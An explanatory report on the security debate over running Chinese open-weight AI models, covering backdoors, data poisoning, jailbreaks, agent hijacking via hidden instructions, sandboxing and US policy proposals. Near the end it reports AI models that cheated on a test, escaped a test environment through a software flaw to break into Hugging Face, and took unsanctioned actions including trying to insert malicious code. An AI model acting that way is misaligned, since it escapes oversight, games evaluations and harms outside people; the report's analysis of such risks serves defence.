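# Security and trust concerns about running Chinese open-weight AI models

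## What it means to download and run a Chinese model

An open-weight AI model is one whose developer publishes its weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone with enough computing power can download and run a copy. Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, publish most of the popular ones, and businesses, universities and AI safety researchers in the West run them. Critics fear that a company under Chinese jurisdiction could hide sabotage in the weights, by its own choice or on the state's orders. Defenders answer that people can inspect a downloaded copy and cut it off from the internet, which they cannot do with a model they rent. The two sides are partly talking about different things, because a download has several parts and people use it in several ways.

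### What a download contains

A language model is a very large formula. It takes text, cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), and computes a probability for every token that could come next. The weights are the numbers in that formula. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a staff paper for a US congressional commission on China, defines them as the learned parameters that determine how a model processes information.

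Training sets these numbers. It starts from random values and runs through a large body of text, about 36 trillion tokens for Alibaba's Qwen3-Max by Luong's figures. After each batch, a program slightly adjusts the weights in the direction that would have made the actual next token more probable. (Formally, it lowers the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next.) The result is a base model, which can only continue text. Further training on chosen examples and graded answers turns it into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests. Since examples shape the weights, someone who can slip their own examples into the training data can shape the weights too. Security researchers call this poisoning when the aim is to plant a behaviour.

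The user downloads a folder, usually from the American site Hugging Face. The weights take up nearly all of it. At two bytes per weight, the smallest Qwen3 model, with 0.6 billion weights, is a little over a gigabyte, and a model with a trillion weights is about two terabytes. The folder also contains a configuration file and the tokenizer, which converts text into tokens and back. It usually includes a chat template, a small program that turns a conversation into a single string of text as the model's input, with markers showing who said what.

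Some folders also contain Python code for models whose design the standard software does not yet support. That code runs on the user's machine when the model loads, though the most common loading library asks for permission first. Weight files can also be a hazard if they use an older format called pickle, which can contain commands that run when the file is opened. The newer safetensors format stores only the numbers and their labels.

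A downloaded model almost never comes with its training data. *Beyond DeepSeek*, a Stanford policy brief by Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), notes that many people reserve the term "open source" for models released with their data and training code, and that few developers release both. An outsider can therefore read every weight in a Chinese model, or in most American open models, without being able to retrace how training produced it.

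### Three ways to use the same model

A person who "uses DeepSeek" may be typing into DeepSeek's app or running software that sends requests to the company's API, which lets one program call another. Either way, the prompts go to DeepSeek's servers. The company can store them, and Chinese authorities can demand them. The company can also change the model without the user's knowledge.

The same person may instead be using a Western host. Because the weights are public, American and European cloud companies can run copies in their own data centres and sell access. The prompts then go to the host, under the host's contract and its country's law, and the developer need not see them. Who can see the prompts therefore depends on who operates the servers. The user must still trust the host to run the weights it advertises. Meinhardt and colleagues point out that Huawei has marketed DeepSeek as part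 of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in sub-Saharan Africa, so a customer there can choose an open model and still depend on a Chinese operator.

Self-hosting means running the downloaded weights on owned or rented machines. No prompts go to the developer, and the copy stays as it was when downloaded. This makes faults harder to correct than in a hosted model. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the earlier version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with open weights, where no one can reliably stop people from using and sharing existing copies. If someone found a fault in a popular Chinese model, every self-hoster would have to hear of it and replace the file.

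Switching from the app to a Western host or one's own machine addresses data collection but doesn't change the model's behaviour, which comes from the weights.

A weight file is a table of numbers and cannot send data anywhere by itself. A separate program, normally written by someone other than the model's developer, uses those numbers to produce text. On a machine with no network connection, that text stays on the machine. The risk is greater with an agent, which is a model with tools, such as a command line or a browser, and a surrounding program that carries out commands in the model's output. One line of output can then copy a folder of passwords to a server abroad. Unlike a chatbot's bad answer, which a person can read and ignore, an agent's bad command may already have run by the time anyone reads it. Flawed code from an offline model can also reach other machines, more slowly, if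 a programmer puts it into a product.

### Four things that people call a backdoor

This report uses "backdoor" in its strict sense, to mean a behaviour that someone has deliberately hidden in a model so that it appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The trigger might be a word, a date or the name of an organisation. For example, a coding model might write sound programs until a prompt mentions a particular defence ministry, and then leave a security hole that an attacker can use. A tester who never mentions the ministry would see nothing wrong.

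Bias from training can look like a deliberately planted backdoor. Arghire (2026), in *Chinese AI Model Writes More Hackable Code*, reported that Alibaba's Qwen3-Coder wrote more vulnerable code for a US organisation than for a Chinese one. Such bias might arise unintentionally, from the training text or from training on politically sensitive subjects that also affected other tasks, but that doesn't make the user who receives the worse code any better off. Testers can usually detect this bias by swapping names in the prompt and comparing the results, whereas a backdoor may be triggered by a phrase that nobody would think to test.

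A model can be vulnerable to attack even if its developer has hidden nothing in it. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get past a model's refusals. In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email, and the agent that reads them obeys. A model that is easily attacked in these ways is dangerous to deploy, but any attacker can exploit the weakness, and it gives the developer no special access. Closed models can be jailbroken too, as Casper and colleagues note. Open weights also let people retrain a model until it stops refusing, which they have already done with thousands of text models.

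The model package can also contain ordinary malware, either in its Python files or in a pickle file. The malware runs when the user loads the model, and it can send data out even if the user is self-hosting. This is the most familiar of the four problems and the easiest to guard against. A user can avoid most of it by accepting only safetensors files and refusing to run bundled code.

### Who might be responsible

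Most political discussion treats the original developer as the suspect. This is reasonable, because the developer controls all of the training and its release reaches every user, but other parties also handle the files.

Anyone may alter a copy and publish the result. A model made from another by further training, merging or compression is called a derivative. Constellation Research, quoting Hugging Face's August 2026 report, puts the number of Qwen derivatives on the site at 151,448, with roughly 180 to 210 more added each day. A person running "Qwen" on a laptop may well have a compressed version from a volunteer's account rather than a file from Alibaba. Casper and colleagues argue that these long chains of modification, often across several countries, make it easier for a single actor to insert a backdoor and harder to work out afterwards who did it.

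Building models from other models also blurs their nationality. Most of the American open models above 100 billion parameters that appeared in the first seven months of 2026 were adaptations of Chinese ones, according to *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻. In the other direction, DeepSeek made some of its smaller R1 models by training Meta's Llama 3 to imitate its large R1 model. *Think You've Eliminated Chinese AI?* (Townsend, 2026) reports research by the network company Cisco showing that a country-of-origin label can hide what a model descends from and the behaviour it has inherited. Provenance, the record of who made a file and what has happened to it since, is a better guide than the label.

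An impostor can upload a harmful package under a name that resembles a famous one and wait for careless users to download it. This takes no skill in training models and no access to anyone's model. The company whose name is imitated has no part in the attack, and a ban on Chinese developers would not stop it.

### The developers and their reach

More than a dozen Chinese organisations release capable open models, and four of them come up constantly in the security debate. The details below come from Meinhardt and colleagues and from Luong, and the licences are for the 2025 models named.

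| Company | Models | Background | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | Qwen | Cloud arm of the listed e-commerce group; releases models in many sizes | Apache 2.0 (Qwen3) |
| DeepSeek | V and R series | Start-up that grew out of the hedge fund High-Flyer | MIT (R1) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi | Start-up with investment from Alibaba and Tencent | MIT, modified to require credit from very large commercial users (Kimi K2) |
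| Z.ai, formerly Zhipu | GLM | Spin-off from Tsinghua University with corporate and state investors; on the US Commerce Department's trade blacklist since January 2025 | MIT (GLM-4.5) |

Apache 2.0 and MIT are standard software licences that let people use, change and redistribute a work with very few conditions. MiniMax, Xiaomi, StepFun, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance also publish models.

Chinese open models passed American ones in total downloads in the summer of 2025. By March 2026, Chinese models had 1.15 billion downloads and American models had 723 million, according to *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which calculated the totals from Hugging Face data on about 1,500 leading language models. Qwen alone accounted for 942 million of the Chinese downloads. Of the new derivatives uploaded in February 2026, 70% were based on Chinese models.

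Later figures are larger, but they do not all measure the same thing. Hugging Face counted about 2.045 billion Qwen downloads on its site from January to mid-August 2026, compared with 418 million for Google's models and 227 million for Meta's. Alibaba's figure of more than 3 billion includes downloads from other platforms, such as China's ModelScope, according to CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026). Rai's *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (2026) reports Alibaba's count of more than 300,000 Qwen derivatives, about twice Hugging Face's count for the same month.

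Download counts are only a rough guide to use. Lambert and Brand point out that automated test systems fetch the same small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million customers adds one to the count. Other measures show the same pattern, though. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many models, handled 86.74 trillion tokens for Chinese models and 18.97 trillion for American ones in one week of October 2026, according to *Led by DeepSeek, Chinese AI models take top five positions* (Chu, 2026) in the state-run *Global Times*. These figures probably overstate the Chinese share of all AI use, since big customers of OpenAI or Anthropic can connect to them directly.

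The best evidence on American businesses' use of Chinese open models is a joint investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. The committees reported in November 2026 that these models were already widely used across the economy and that much of this use was hard to track (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) lists the companies they examined: Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which owns the coding tool Cursor.

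Safety researchers want open weights because much of their work involves recording a model's internal activity, retraining it to misbehave, or removing a safeguard to see what happens. A closed model's API allows little of this. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier. Researchers in other areas of AI also favor open models. At the latest editions of three leading AI conferences, NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML, papers using only open-weight models, from any country, outnumbered those using only closed ones by three to one, according to Hugging Face figures in a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026).

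So many of the models are Chinese mostly because of what was available. Qwen3 came in eight sizes, so a researcher could try an idea on a small model that runs on one graphics card and then check it on a larger one. The licences were permissive and the quality was high. Meinhardt and colleagues counted 22 releases from five Chinese laboratories that, in December 2025, ranked above the best American open model on Chatbot Arena, where users compare answers blind.

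The leading open models now trail closed ones by two to five months on a composite ranking, 凤凰网 reports, but the gap varies by test. On one software engineering test, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 each solved 69% of tasks, compared with 70% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. On a test of scientific work, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 13% and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 63%. Western companies have begun to compete again, with new open models this autumn from Meta, Nvidia, Mistral and others. Researchers with years of results on one Qwen checkpoint (a saved version of the weights) still have a reason to keep using it, because new results are easiest to compare with old ones from the same checkpoint.

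## The case for keeping Chinese weights out

The politicians and security firms that most want to restrict Chinese models base their case on what a developer could do and how late anyone would notice. They do not claim to have found a planted backdoor in one. Chinese law can compel a developer to help the state, and outsiders cannot rule out sabotage because they cannot read weights as they read program code. The models are also built into other products under other names, which makes them slow to remove. Proponents of restrictions argue that a government that waits for proof will get it only once its economy depends on the models, and will repeat an expensive mistake that the United States made with network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei.

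### The state's power over developers

China's National Intelligence Law took effect on 28 June 2017. Article 7 obliges organisations and citizens to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work", as quoted in an April letter to Airbnb from the House Committee on Homeland Security (2026) and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. It also obliges them to keep secret any intelligence work they learn about. Article 14 allows an intelligence agency to require "necessary support, assistance or cooperation" from a particular company, in the translation by China Justice Observer (2020).

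Articles 2 to 4 of China's National Intelligence Law describe intelligence work very broadly. According to *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, an analysis on the Washington International Trade Association's website, this work includes collecting open or secret information, in China or abroad, to protect almost any national interest, even economic prosperity. The authorities can detain or prosecute people who "obstruct" intelligence work. The law does not define obstruction, so a manager cannot know whether declining to help counts.

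Lawyers disagree about whether any of this applies to how a product is designed. On a narrow reading, the help must be "necessary", the agency must be acting lawfully, and intelligence work means collecting information. Handing over a server's logs easily fits that description. It is less clear that making a model write insecure code for a foreign navy does, though an agency could call this preparation for collecting information. Huawei relied on a narrow reading in 2018, when its Chinese lawyers told the US telecoms regulator that no Chinese law let the state order a manufacturer to plant backdoors.

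The reply is that the law's wording hardly matters. The Government of Canada's *China's intelligence law and the country's future intelligence competitions* says the law "codifies existing practice", which suggests that the agencies expected cooperation before any statute required it. The two House committees told Airbnb that companies like Alibaba have no practical ability to resist state demands. This is the safer assumption for security planning, because a company would have little chance of contesting such an order and could not disclose it. However, this shows only that the state could ask for cooperation, not that it has done so.

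The legal passage in the committees' letter is about companies that send prompts to a remote API, where a Chinese provider might have to hand those prompts over. A writer in the national security magazine War on the Rocks also applies the law to open-weight models, but the harm described, proprietary code reaching systems that Chinese security services can search, still requires someone to send the code. For self-hosted weights, the law matters only if the state would use it to have something planted in them before release.

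### What inspection can and cannot settle

Auditors can search ordinary software's source code for a line that copies passwords, but a model's weight file contains no such line. The model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers acting together, and nobody can reliably identify the ones that would make it write insecure code for a particular ministry. Auditors therefore mostly run the model and examine its output, which shows only how it responds to the prompts they tried.

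Guessing a backdoor's trigger is impractical even if the trigger is short. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, there are 150,000³, or about 3.4 × 10¹⁵, possible three-token triggers. Trying them all at a thousand a second would take more than 100,000 years. Researchers have better methods than guessing, but the critics argue that a model that passes their tests could still have a backdoor. In April the committees asked Airbnb whether anyone had independently audited its Qwen weights for backdoors and, if not, whether the company had discussed doing so.

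Some critics think the danger doesn't depend on an order from Beijing. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, argued in June that wide adoption embeds party ideology and security weaknesses in foreign systems "even when no one in Beijing lifts a finger" (CNAS, 2026). This argument doesn't depend on how the dispute over the intelligence law is resolved. But it is about careless training and trained-in bias, which can occur in American models too.

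### What the House inquiry found

The House Committee on Homeland Security and the select committee published their joint report on 20 November 2026, after a seven-month inquiry under their Republican chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar. The committees collected documents and written answers from Airbnb, Anysphere and DoorDash, reviewed internal evaluation records, received classified briefings, and met federal agencies, AI developers and academics.

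The three companies use the models differently. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on servers in the United States. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports that one handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises about 250,000 support cases and calls. Anysphere built Composer 2, the flagship model of its Cursor coding tool, on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and sold it under its own name. The committees say the public learned of the Chinese base only after an independent developer identified it. DoorDash had put into use 25 Chinese model families, counting only those that cost at least $5,000 to run.

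Composer 2 is good evidence that a new name can hide a model's origin. The evidence that models are slow to remove is more mixed. DoorDash estimated that replacing one model inside a larger system could take up to six months, but said it could switch most of its other uses almost at once (Constantin, 2026, *Cursor, Airbnb and DoorDash run Chinese AI models, House report finds*). Anysphere told the committees only that it "plans to explore" phasing the models out, and gave no timetable. The harder cases are probably companies that do not know which models they run, and an inquiry that relies on asking companies about their models will tend to miss them.

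The chairmen also see a strategy behind the low prices. In a letter to Anysphere, quoted in MeriTalk's *Congress Opens Inquiry Into Chinese AI and Data Security Concerns*, they warned that American business, government and defence suppliers could come to depend on models shaped by Chinese strategic aims. Their report cites a State Council instruction to build an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and state support that helps developers sustain heavy losses. It also cites new licences that require some large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. IANS notes that a company can keep using a model it has already downloaded if later terms get worse. Worse terms would therefore mainly affect users who want the next version.

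On security, the committees found that the behaviour of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". They also found more broadly that the risks are growing, and Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), a blog's summary of the report, describes two pieces of evidence for this. Independent researchers got less secure code from some Chinese models when prompts mentioned politically sensitive topics. A US government institute and an American AI developer judged that the newest open model from Zhipu (Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits by itself. Someone could cut that model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to between 3% and 6% for an estimated $4,400.

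The coding result supports the committees' worry about tests, since a standard benchmark would not include those topics. But the researchers found the problem by comparing prompts, which any evaluator can do after thinking of the right comparison. The Zhipu result is about what criminals could do with a capable model, and criminals would still have that model if American companies kept it off their servers. Neither result shows that anyone planted anything in the models. The report has a classified annex, so the committees may have evidence that the public cannot see.

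The chairmen also complain about distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. They say that major Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. That may be a reason to penalise the developers, but a user can learn little from it about whether the resulting weights are safe.

According to IANS, the committees concede that a company using servers in the United States is much less likely to send its users' data straight to China. This removes much of the April letter's data argument as it applies to Airbnb, but the concerns about behaviour and dependence remain.

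### How far the proposals go

Neither the chairmen nor Booz Allen, a consulting firm that works for the US government, has called for a general ban. In a July letter to DoorDash, the chairmen accepted that companies choose these models for their price, capability and ease of customisation. They asked for "appropriately tailored safeguards in sensitive and high-risk applications", according to the House Committee on Homeland Security's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Continue Joint Investigation Into Security Risks* (2026).

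The final report makes 12 recommendations. Smalley reports that the chairmen would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. Bot Mutiny adds that the bar would also cover federal systems, with a narrow process for waivers. The October order described in the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) is much narrower, covering only DeepSeek and only federal civilian agencies. Other recommendations are to fund an American open-weight programme, test Chinese models systematically and introduce an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer its guests under these recommendations.

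Booz Allen's *What's in America's Code?* (2026) followed a test in which some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the user was described as working for the US government. The firm wants the government to block Chinese and other untrusted models by default, but its advice to private companies is milder.

| Setting | House chairmen | Booz Allen |
|---|---|---|
| Federal government and its contractors | Bar Chinese-developed models from federal systems and contract work, with narrow waivers | Block Chinese and other untrusted models by default, and remove those already in use |
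| Critical infrastructure | Bar them from high-risk functions | Block them by default, and remove those already in use |
| Other private companies | Make the models inside products easier to trace | Keep untrusted foreign models out of sensitive coding work unless the company has had them independently tested, controls them by contract and monitors them continuously |

Booz Allen makes no recommendation about academic research, but a ban on Chinese models in federal systems and contract work could still affect safety researchers at government laboratories or at universities working under federal contracts. According to SecurityWeek, Moolenaar's bill, the No Adversarial AI Act, would stop federal agencies from buying or running models from China and other adversaries, with exceptions for research and counterterrorism.

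Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the code flaws on purpose, but it argues that a model should stay out of sensitive systems unless someone can prove it trustworthy. Taken literally, that standard would rule out every current model, including American ones. The firm's preference for American or allied models therefore rests largely on accountability, because a vendor under American or allied law has to honour its contract and can be held responsible for a failure. Booz Allen also argues that a ban would be symmetrical, since China has approved no leading American model for public use. That argument concerns fairness between states and has no bearing on whether the weights are safe. The firm has a commercial interest too, because it has invested in the kind of testing tools it says the country needs.

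A calculation shows why someone might restrict a model without proof of sabotage. Let *p* be the extra probability of sabotage from using a Chinese model instead of its replacement, *L* the loss if sabotage happens, and *c* the extra cost of the replacement. Switching makes sense when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*. To take invented figures, if a flaw in a weapons system would cost $1 billion and a different model would cost $1 million more, switching is worthwhile when *p* is above one in a thousand. If the worst outcome is a bad answer to a holidaymaker, *L* is small and the cheaper model may be the better choice. Supporters of restrictions add that *c* grows every year as companies build more on the models, so switching later costs more. The weakness of the argument is that nobody knows how to estimate *p*.

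### The comparison with Huawei

In 2012 the House intelligence committee warned that equipment from Huawei and ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer, threatened American networks. Carriers, mostly small and rural, kept buying it because it was affordable and worked. Congress later funded a $5 billion programme to "rip and replace" it, which Booz Allen notes was still under way in 2026. Garbarino and Moolenaar expect models to be harder to remove, because equipment is easier to find than a model that people have adapted, renamed and put into other products.

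The comparison is strongest on economics. Buyers choose on price, which does not reflect the risk to the country, and officials act late. Mark Montgomery of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a think tank, told Smalley that companies and utilities will always ignore security to get a lower upfront cost.

The comparison with network equipment works less well for control. Network equipment needs software updates from its maker for years. An update could make a router malicious even if it passed every inspection when it was bought, so the buyer has to trust the maker for as long as the router runs. A downloaded checkpoint does not change. Anything its developer wanted to hide had to be there at release, and anyone can keep a copy and study it, including with methods that researchers invent later. If the Chinese state pressures the developer next year, the developer cannot change copies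 that people already have.

A user who moves to every new Qwen release is in effect taking updates from Alibaba, though the user decides when and can test each release first. A backdoor could also stay inactive until a certain date, or until an agent reads a phrase that an attacker has put on a web page. The attacker would have to build the backdoor in before release and could not change it afterwards. Customers of a Chinese company's app or API are in a position much closer to that of Huawei's customers, because the company can change the model at any time.

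Replacing a model is also easier than replacing radio equipment on a tower, since it mostly means installing another file and testing the system again. Finding every copy is harder, and the chairmen's bill of materials may help more with that than a ban would. An organisation with a list of the models it runs can remove one when evidence of a problem appears, and it would need such a list to be sure of complying with a ban.

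## The case for running them freely on one's own machines

People who oppose restrictions on Chinese open models argue that a downloaded copy is one of the easier AI systems to make safe, because its owner decides what it can connect to. Anyone can study the file for as long as copies exist, so a developer who hid something in it would risk exposure for years. Nobody has publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model. The usual alternative is a closed Western model, which outsiders cannot inspect. These arguments make a good case for open weights in general but are less convincing as reasons to trust a particular Chinese developer.

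### Who makes the case

The argument intensified in July 2026, when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which could compete with Anthropic's Fable 5 on some coding tests. *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) described reports that the White House was considering restricting Chinese open models. On 24 July a group of technology companies responded with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Some commentators date the letter to 27 July, the day Nvidia launched the separate Open Secure AI Alliance. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by 3 August. Google and OpenAI joined late, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026), and Anthropic did not sign.

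The signatories want the US government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power, and to invest in shared datasets and testing tools. They also want it to avoid "premature restrictions on open models" and to allow legitimate distillation. They concede that nobody can recall published weights and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that a large community of outside researchers will find and fix faults.

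The letter never mentions China, so signing it does not mean endorsing Qwen or Kimi. The security firm CrowdStrike signed, although its tests had found that DeepSeek-R1 wrote less secure code when prompts involved subjects sensitive to the Chinese Communist Party. DoorDash, one of the three companies in the House inquiry, signed too. TechRadar reports that nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies have explicitly opposed limits on Chinese models, warning of higher costs for smaller developers.

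Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, called it a "misconception" that downloaded Chinese models give Beijing a backdoor, according to Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026). He said a company can retrain such a model and "you can guardrail it as you desire", as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Jensen Huang argues American companies should be allowed to use Chinese AI*. Clément Delangue, the chief executive of Hugging Face, similarly said on television that American companies can modify open models and run them themselves, which helps make the models safe wherever they come from (CBS News, *Transcript*, 2026).

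Both men had money at stake. Huang told Axios that wider use of open models would mean selling "a lot more NVIDIA computers". Hugging Face's business depends on people sharing models. Nvidia has also agreed to buy Hugging Face for $12.9 billion and hopes to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Still Targets First-Half 2027 Close for Hugging Face Deal* (2026). Two of the most prominent advocates on this side may therefore soon work for the same company. Stan (2026) reports in *DOJ looks into Nvidia's $12.9B Hugging Face deal, Reuters reports* that the US Justice Department is asking whether the deal would let Nvidia control a key distribution point for AI.

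Smaller companies mostly care about price. Kimi K3 cost $15 per million output tokens at release, compared with $50 for Fable 5. *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Michele Catasta, president of the coding company Replit, welcomed that pressure on prices and said a ban would "create an awful precedent". Companies that sell closed models have the opposite interest, yet even Anthropic says it has never advocated a ban on open weights. These commercial interests don't make the arguments wrong, but they mean that a long list of signatures adds little to them.

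### What self-hosting cuts off

The strongest argument is about data. In a Nikkei Asia article republished by KrASIA, Kyle Miller, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, was asked about Chinese models sending user data to Beijing. He said "that simply cannot happen" if the model runs on the user's own infrastructure. Self-hosting also keeps data from American suppliers. Pierre Baque, whose company sells AI design software to manufacturers, said in the same article that many European and American manufacturers use Chinese open models because they do not want to send critical data to Anthropic or OpenAI.

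Hugging Face found it useful to run a model on its own machines in July, after an autonomous AI agent broke into its systems. The company wanted AI to help analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions. It first tried closed models through their APIs, but the providers' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on its own machines, so the analysis sent none of the attacker's data or the credentials mentioned in the log outside the company. Delangue later said that his staff had used a version modified by Nvidia.

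Critics accept that a model running on American hardware sends no data to China. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, an article by a former State Department official who wants tighter controls, grants this but calls it "not enough". Miller's claim that the user has "full control over the model" is too strong, because the user controls where the model runs and what it can reach but did not choose what it learned.

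Huang's answer is the sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can use only the files and network addresses its owner allows. An agent that fixes bugs may need access to only one code repository. If a hidden trigger made it try to copy passwords to a foreign server, the sandbox would block the connection. A sandbox helps less against insecure code, because people take the code out of the sandbox and use it. Sandboxes can also fail. The intruder at Hugging Face turned out to be two OpenAI models that had escaped from a test environment by exploiting a previously unknown software flaw.

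Retraining is a weaker safeguard than Huang and Delangue imply. It changes how a model behaves on the kinds of examples used in retraining, but an owner who doesn't know a backdoor's trigger cannot deliberately include it in those examples or confirm afterwards that the backdoor is gone. A company that has added its own safeguards to Kimi therefore knows more about how the model handles ordinary requests than about how it might respond to a trigger.

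Supporters of running these models freely reply that users should limit any agent's permissions and review its code, even if the agent is American. People who run a model on their own machine can also take it offline for work that needs no connection, such as studying the model's internal activity in a laboratory. This removes most of the ways a backdoor could cause harm outside the experiment.

### Exposure as a deterrent

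Publishing weights also makes sabotage riskier for the developer. A company that serves a model through an API could give one customer an altered version for a week and then withdraw it, leaving little evidence. Published weights go to everyone, including rivals, foreign intelligence agencies and thousands of academics, and the company cannot take them back. If a backdoor is triggered, a self-hoster who has kept records can run the same prompt through the same checkpoint and show other people the result. The developer would probably lose most of its foreign customers. Other Chinese developers would suffer too, which would hurt a government that wants its open models to have international influence.

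A developer has reason not to plant a backdoor if the expected loss from being caught is greater than the gain. The expected loss is the loss if caught multiplied by the probability that someone finds the backdoor and convinces others that it was deliberate. Permanent publication raises that probability, because every year brings another chance of discovery. If the chance of discovery were 5% a year, the probability of discovery within ten years would be about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰). Better search methods would raise these odds.

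This argument depends on detection being reasonably likely. People can search a public file indefinitely, but if their chance of finding anything in a given year is close to zero, waiting barely helps. Finding the behaviour also may not prove that it was deliberate. If a model writes bad code for one ministry, the cause could be an unintended bias from training, and the developer could say so. An attacker might also get everything it wanted in the first year, and a discovery in the tenth would come after people had stopped running the model.

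If an intelligence agency orders the backdoor, the agency benefits but the company loses its customers. A government preparing for war might not care much about Alibaba's foreign sales. The prospect of losing customers should therefore deter a company acting for itself more than a state that can give it orders.

A better reply in favour of running the models freely is that a backdoor in a public file is hard to use effectively, which makes *G* smaller. The attacker has to design it before release, without knowing which checkpoint a target will choose or whether the target will retrain it first. Anyone who learns the trigger can use it, including against Chinese companies that run the same weights. An intelligence agency that can already break into a network by ordinary hacking would often prefer that. This reply holds even if detection is poor, but it is less persuasive for a very popular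 model, where one backdoor might reach thousands of organisations at once.

### The absence of a documented case

Jason Corso, a professor of AI at the University of Michigan, told Nikkei Asia that a backdoor was "theoretically possible" but that he knew of no documented instance. He thinks one would be hard to build because current models do not reliably retain the conditional triggers an attacker would have to train into them. Jason Martin, a researcher at the security firm HiddenLayer, says in Gradient Flow's *Are Chinese open-weights Models a Hidden Security Risk?* that he sees "nothing intrinsic in the weights" that would compromise a user. His firm examined DeepSeek-R1 and found no country-specific backdoor.

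How reassuring it is when a search finds no backdoor depends on how likely the search was to find one if it existed. If someone thinks a model has a backdoor with probability *p*, and a search with no false alarms would find it with probability *s*, then finding nothing lowers the probability to *p*(1 − *s*) / (1 − *ps*). Starting from an invented 2%, a search that catches nine backdoors in ten would lower it to about 0.2%, while one that catches two in ten would lower it only to about 1.6%.

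Few of the companies that distribute Chinese models claim to have tested them. Just Security found only one major cloud provider, Microsoft, that had publicly claimed to have specifically tested a Chinese model, DeepSeek-R1. Microsoft now states in its documentation that models it does not sell directly, which include the Chinese open ones, "have not been evaluated by Microsoft", and it leaves safety testing to the customer. The UK's AI Security Institute, which has operated since 2023, published its first standalone assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, only this year. Billions of downloads do little to uncover hidden behaviour, because ordinary users are unlikely to come across a rare trigger for it.

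On the other hand, some of the people looking for backdoors have a motive to find them. Gao and Huang (2026), in *GT investigates*, quote an Axios report from July in which a source described a push within the US government to highlight potential backdoors in Chinese models instead of banning them. They also quote Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser, who suggested having every agency issue "soft law that creates FUD" (fear, uncertainty and doubt). Gao and Huang write for the *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in presenting security warnings as propaganda. Still, officials who wanted to publicise a backdoor would probably have done so if they had found one, unless the evidence was classified. Their silence is therefore slightly stronger evidence against a backdoor than that of a cloud company that never looked.

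### The comparison with closed models

Eugene Lee, an AI engineer in Hong Kong, told Nikkei Asia that closed models are black boxes. Outsiders cannot see how the developer trained them, whether they contain a backdoor or where they might suddenly fail. The July letter's signatories also warn that closed models can "fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect".

The OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face had been trying to cheat on a test. Sherman (2026), in *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence*, points out that the roles were reversed, since an American model was out of control and a Chinese one was helping the defence. On 4 August the UK institute reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 had together taken 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during safety tests. In the most serious case, an agent tried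 to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

These incidents show that American models are not guaranteed to behave safely. But they were failures of control, and nobody has suggested that the developers planted the behaviour, so they are weak evidence about whether a Chinese developer might plant something. A capable open model could misbehave in the same way. People also found the closed models' faults partly by testing them. According to Just Security, American developers publish extensive evaluations of their models, while Chinese developers do not. Lee's complaint about hidden training data applies equally to Qwen, Kimi and DeepSeek.

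Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputes the letter's broader claim that open models help defenders more than attackers, and thinks the opposite is at least as likely. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". This dispute, like the House committees' finding about Zhipu's model, is mostly about what criminals can do with capable weights, and has little bearing on whether Western companies and laboratories should run them.

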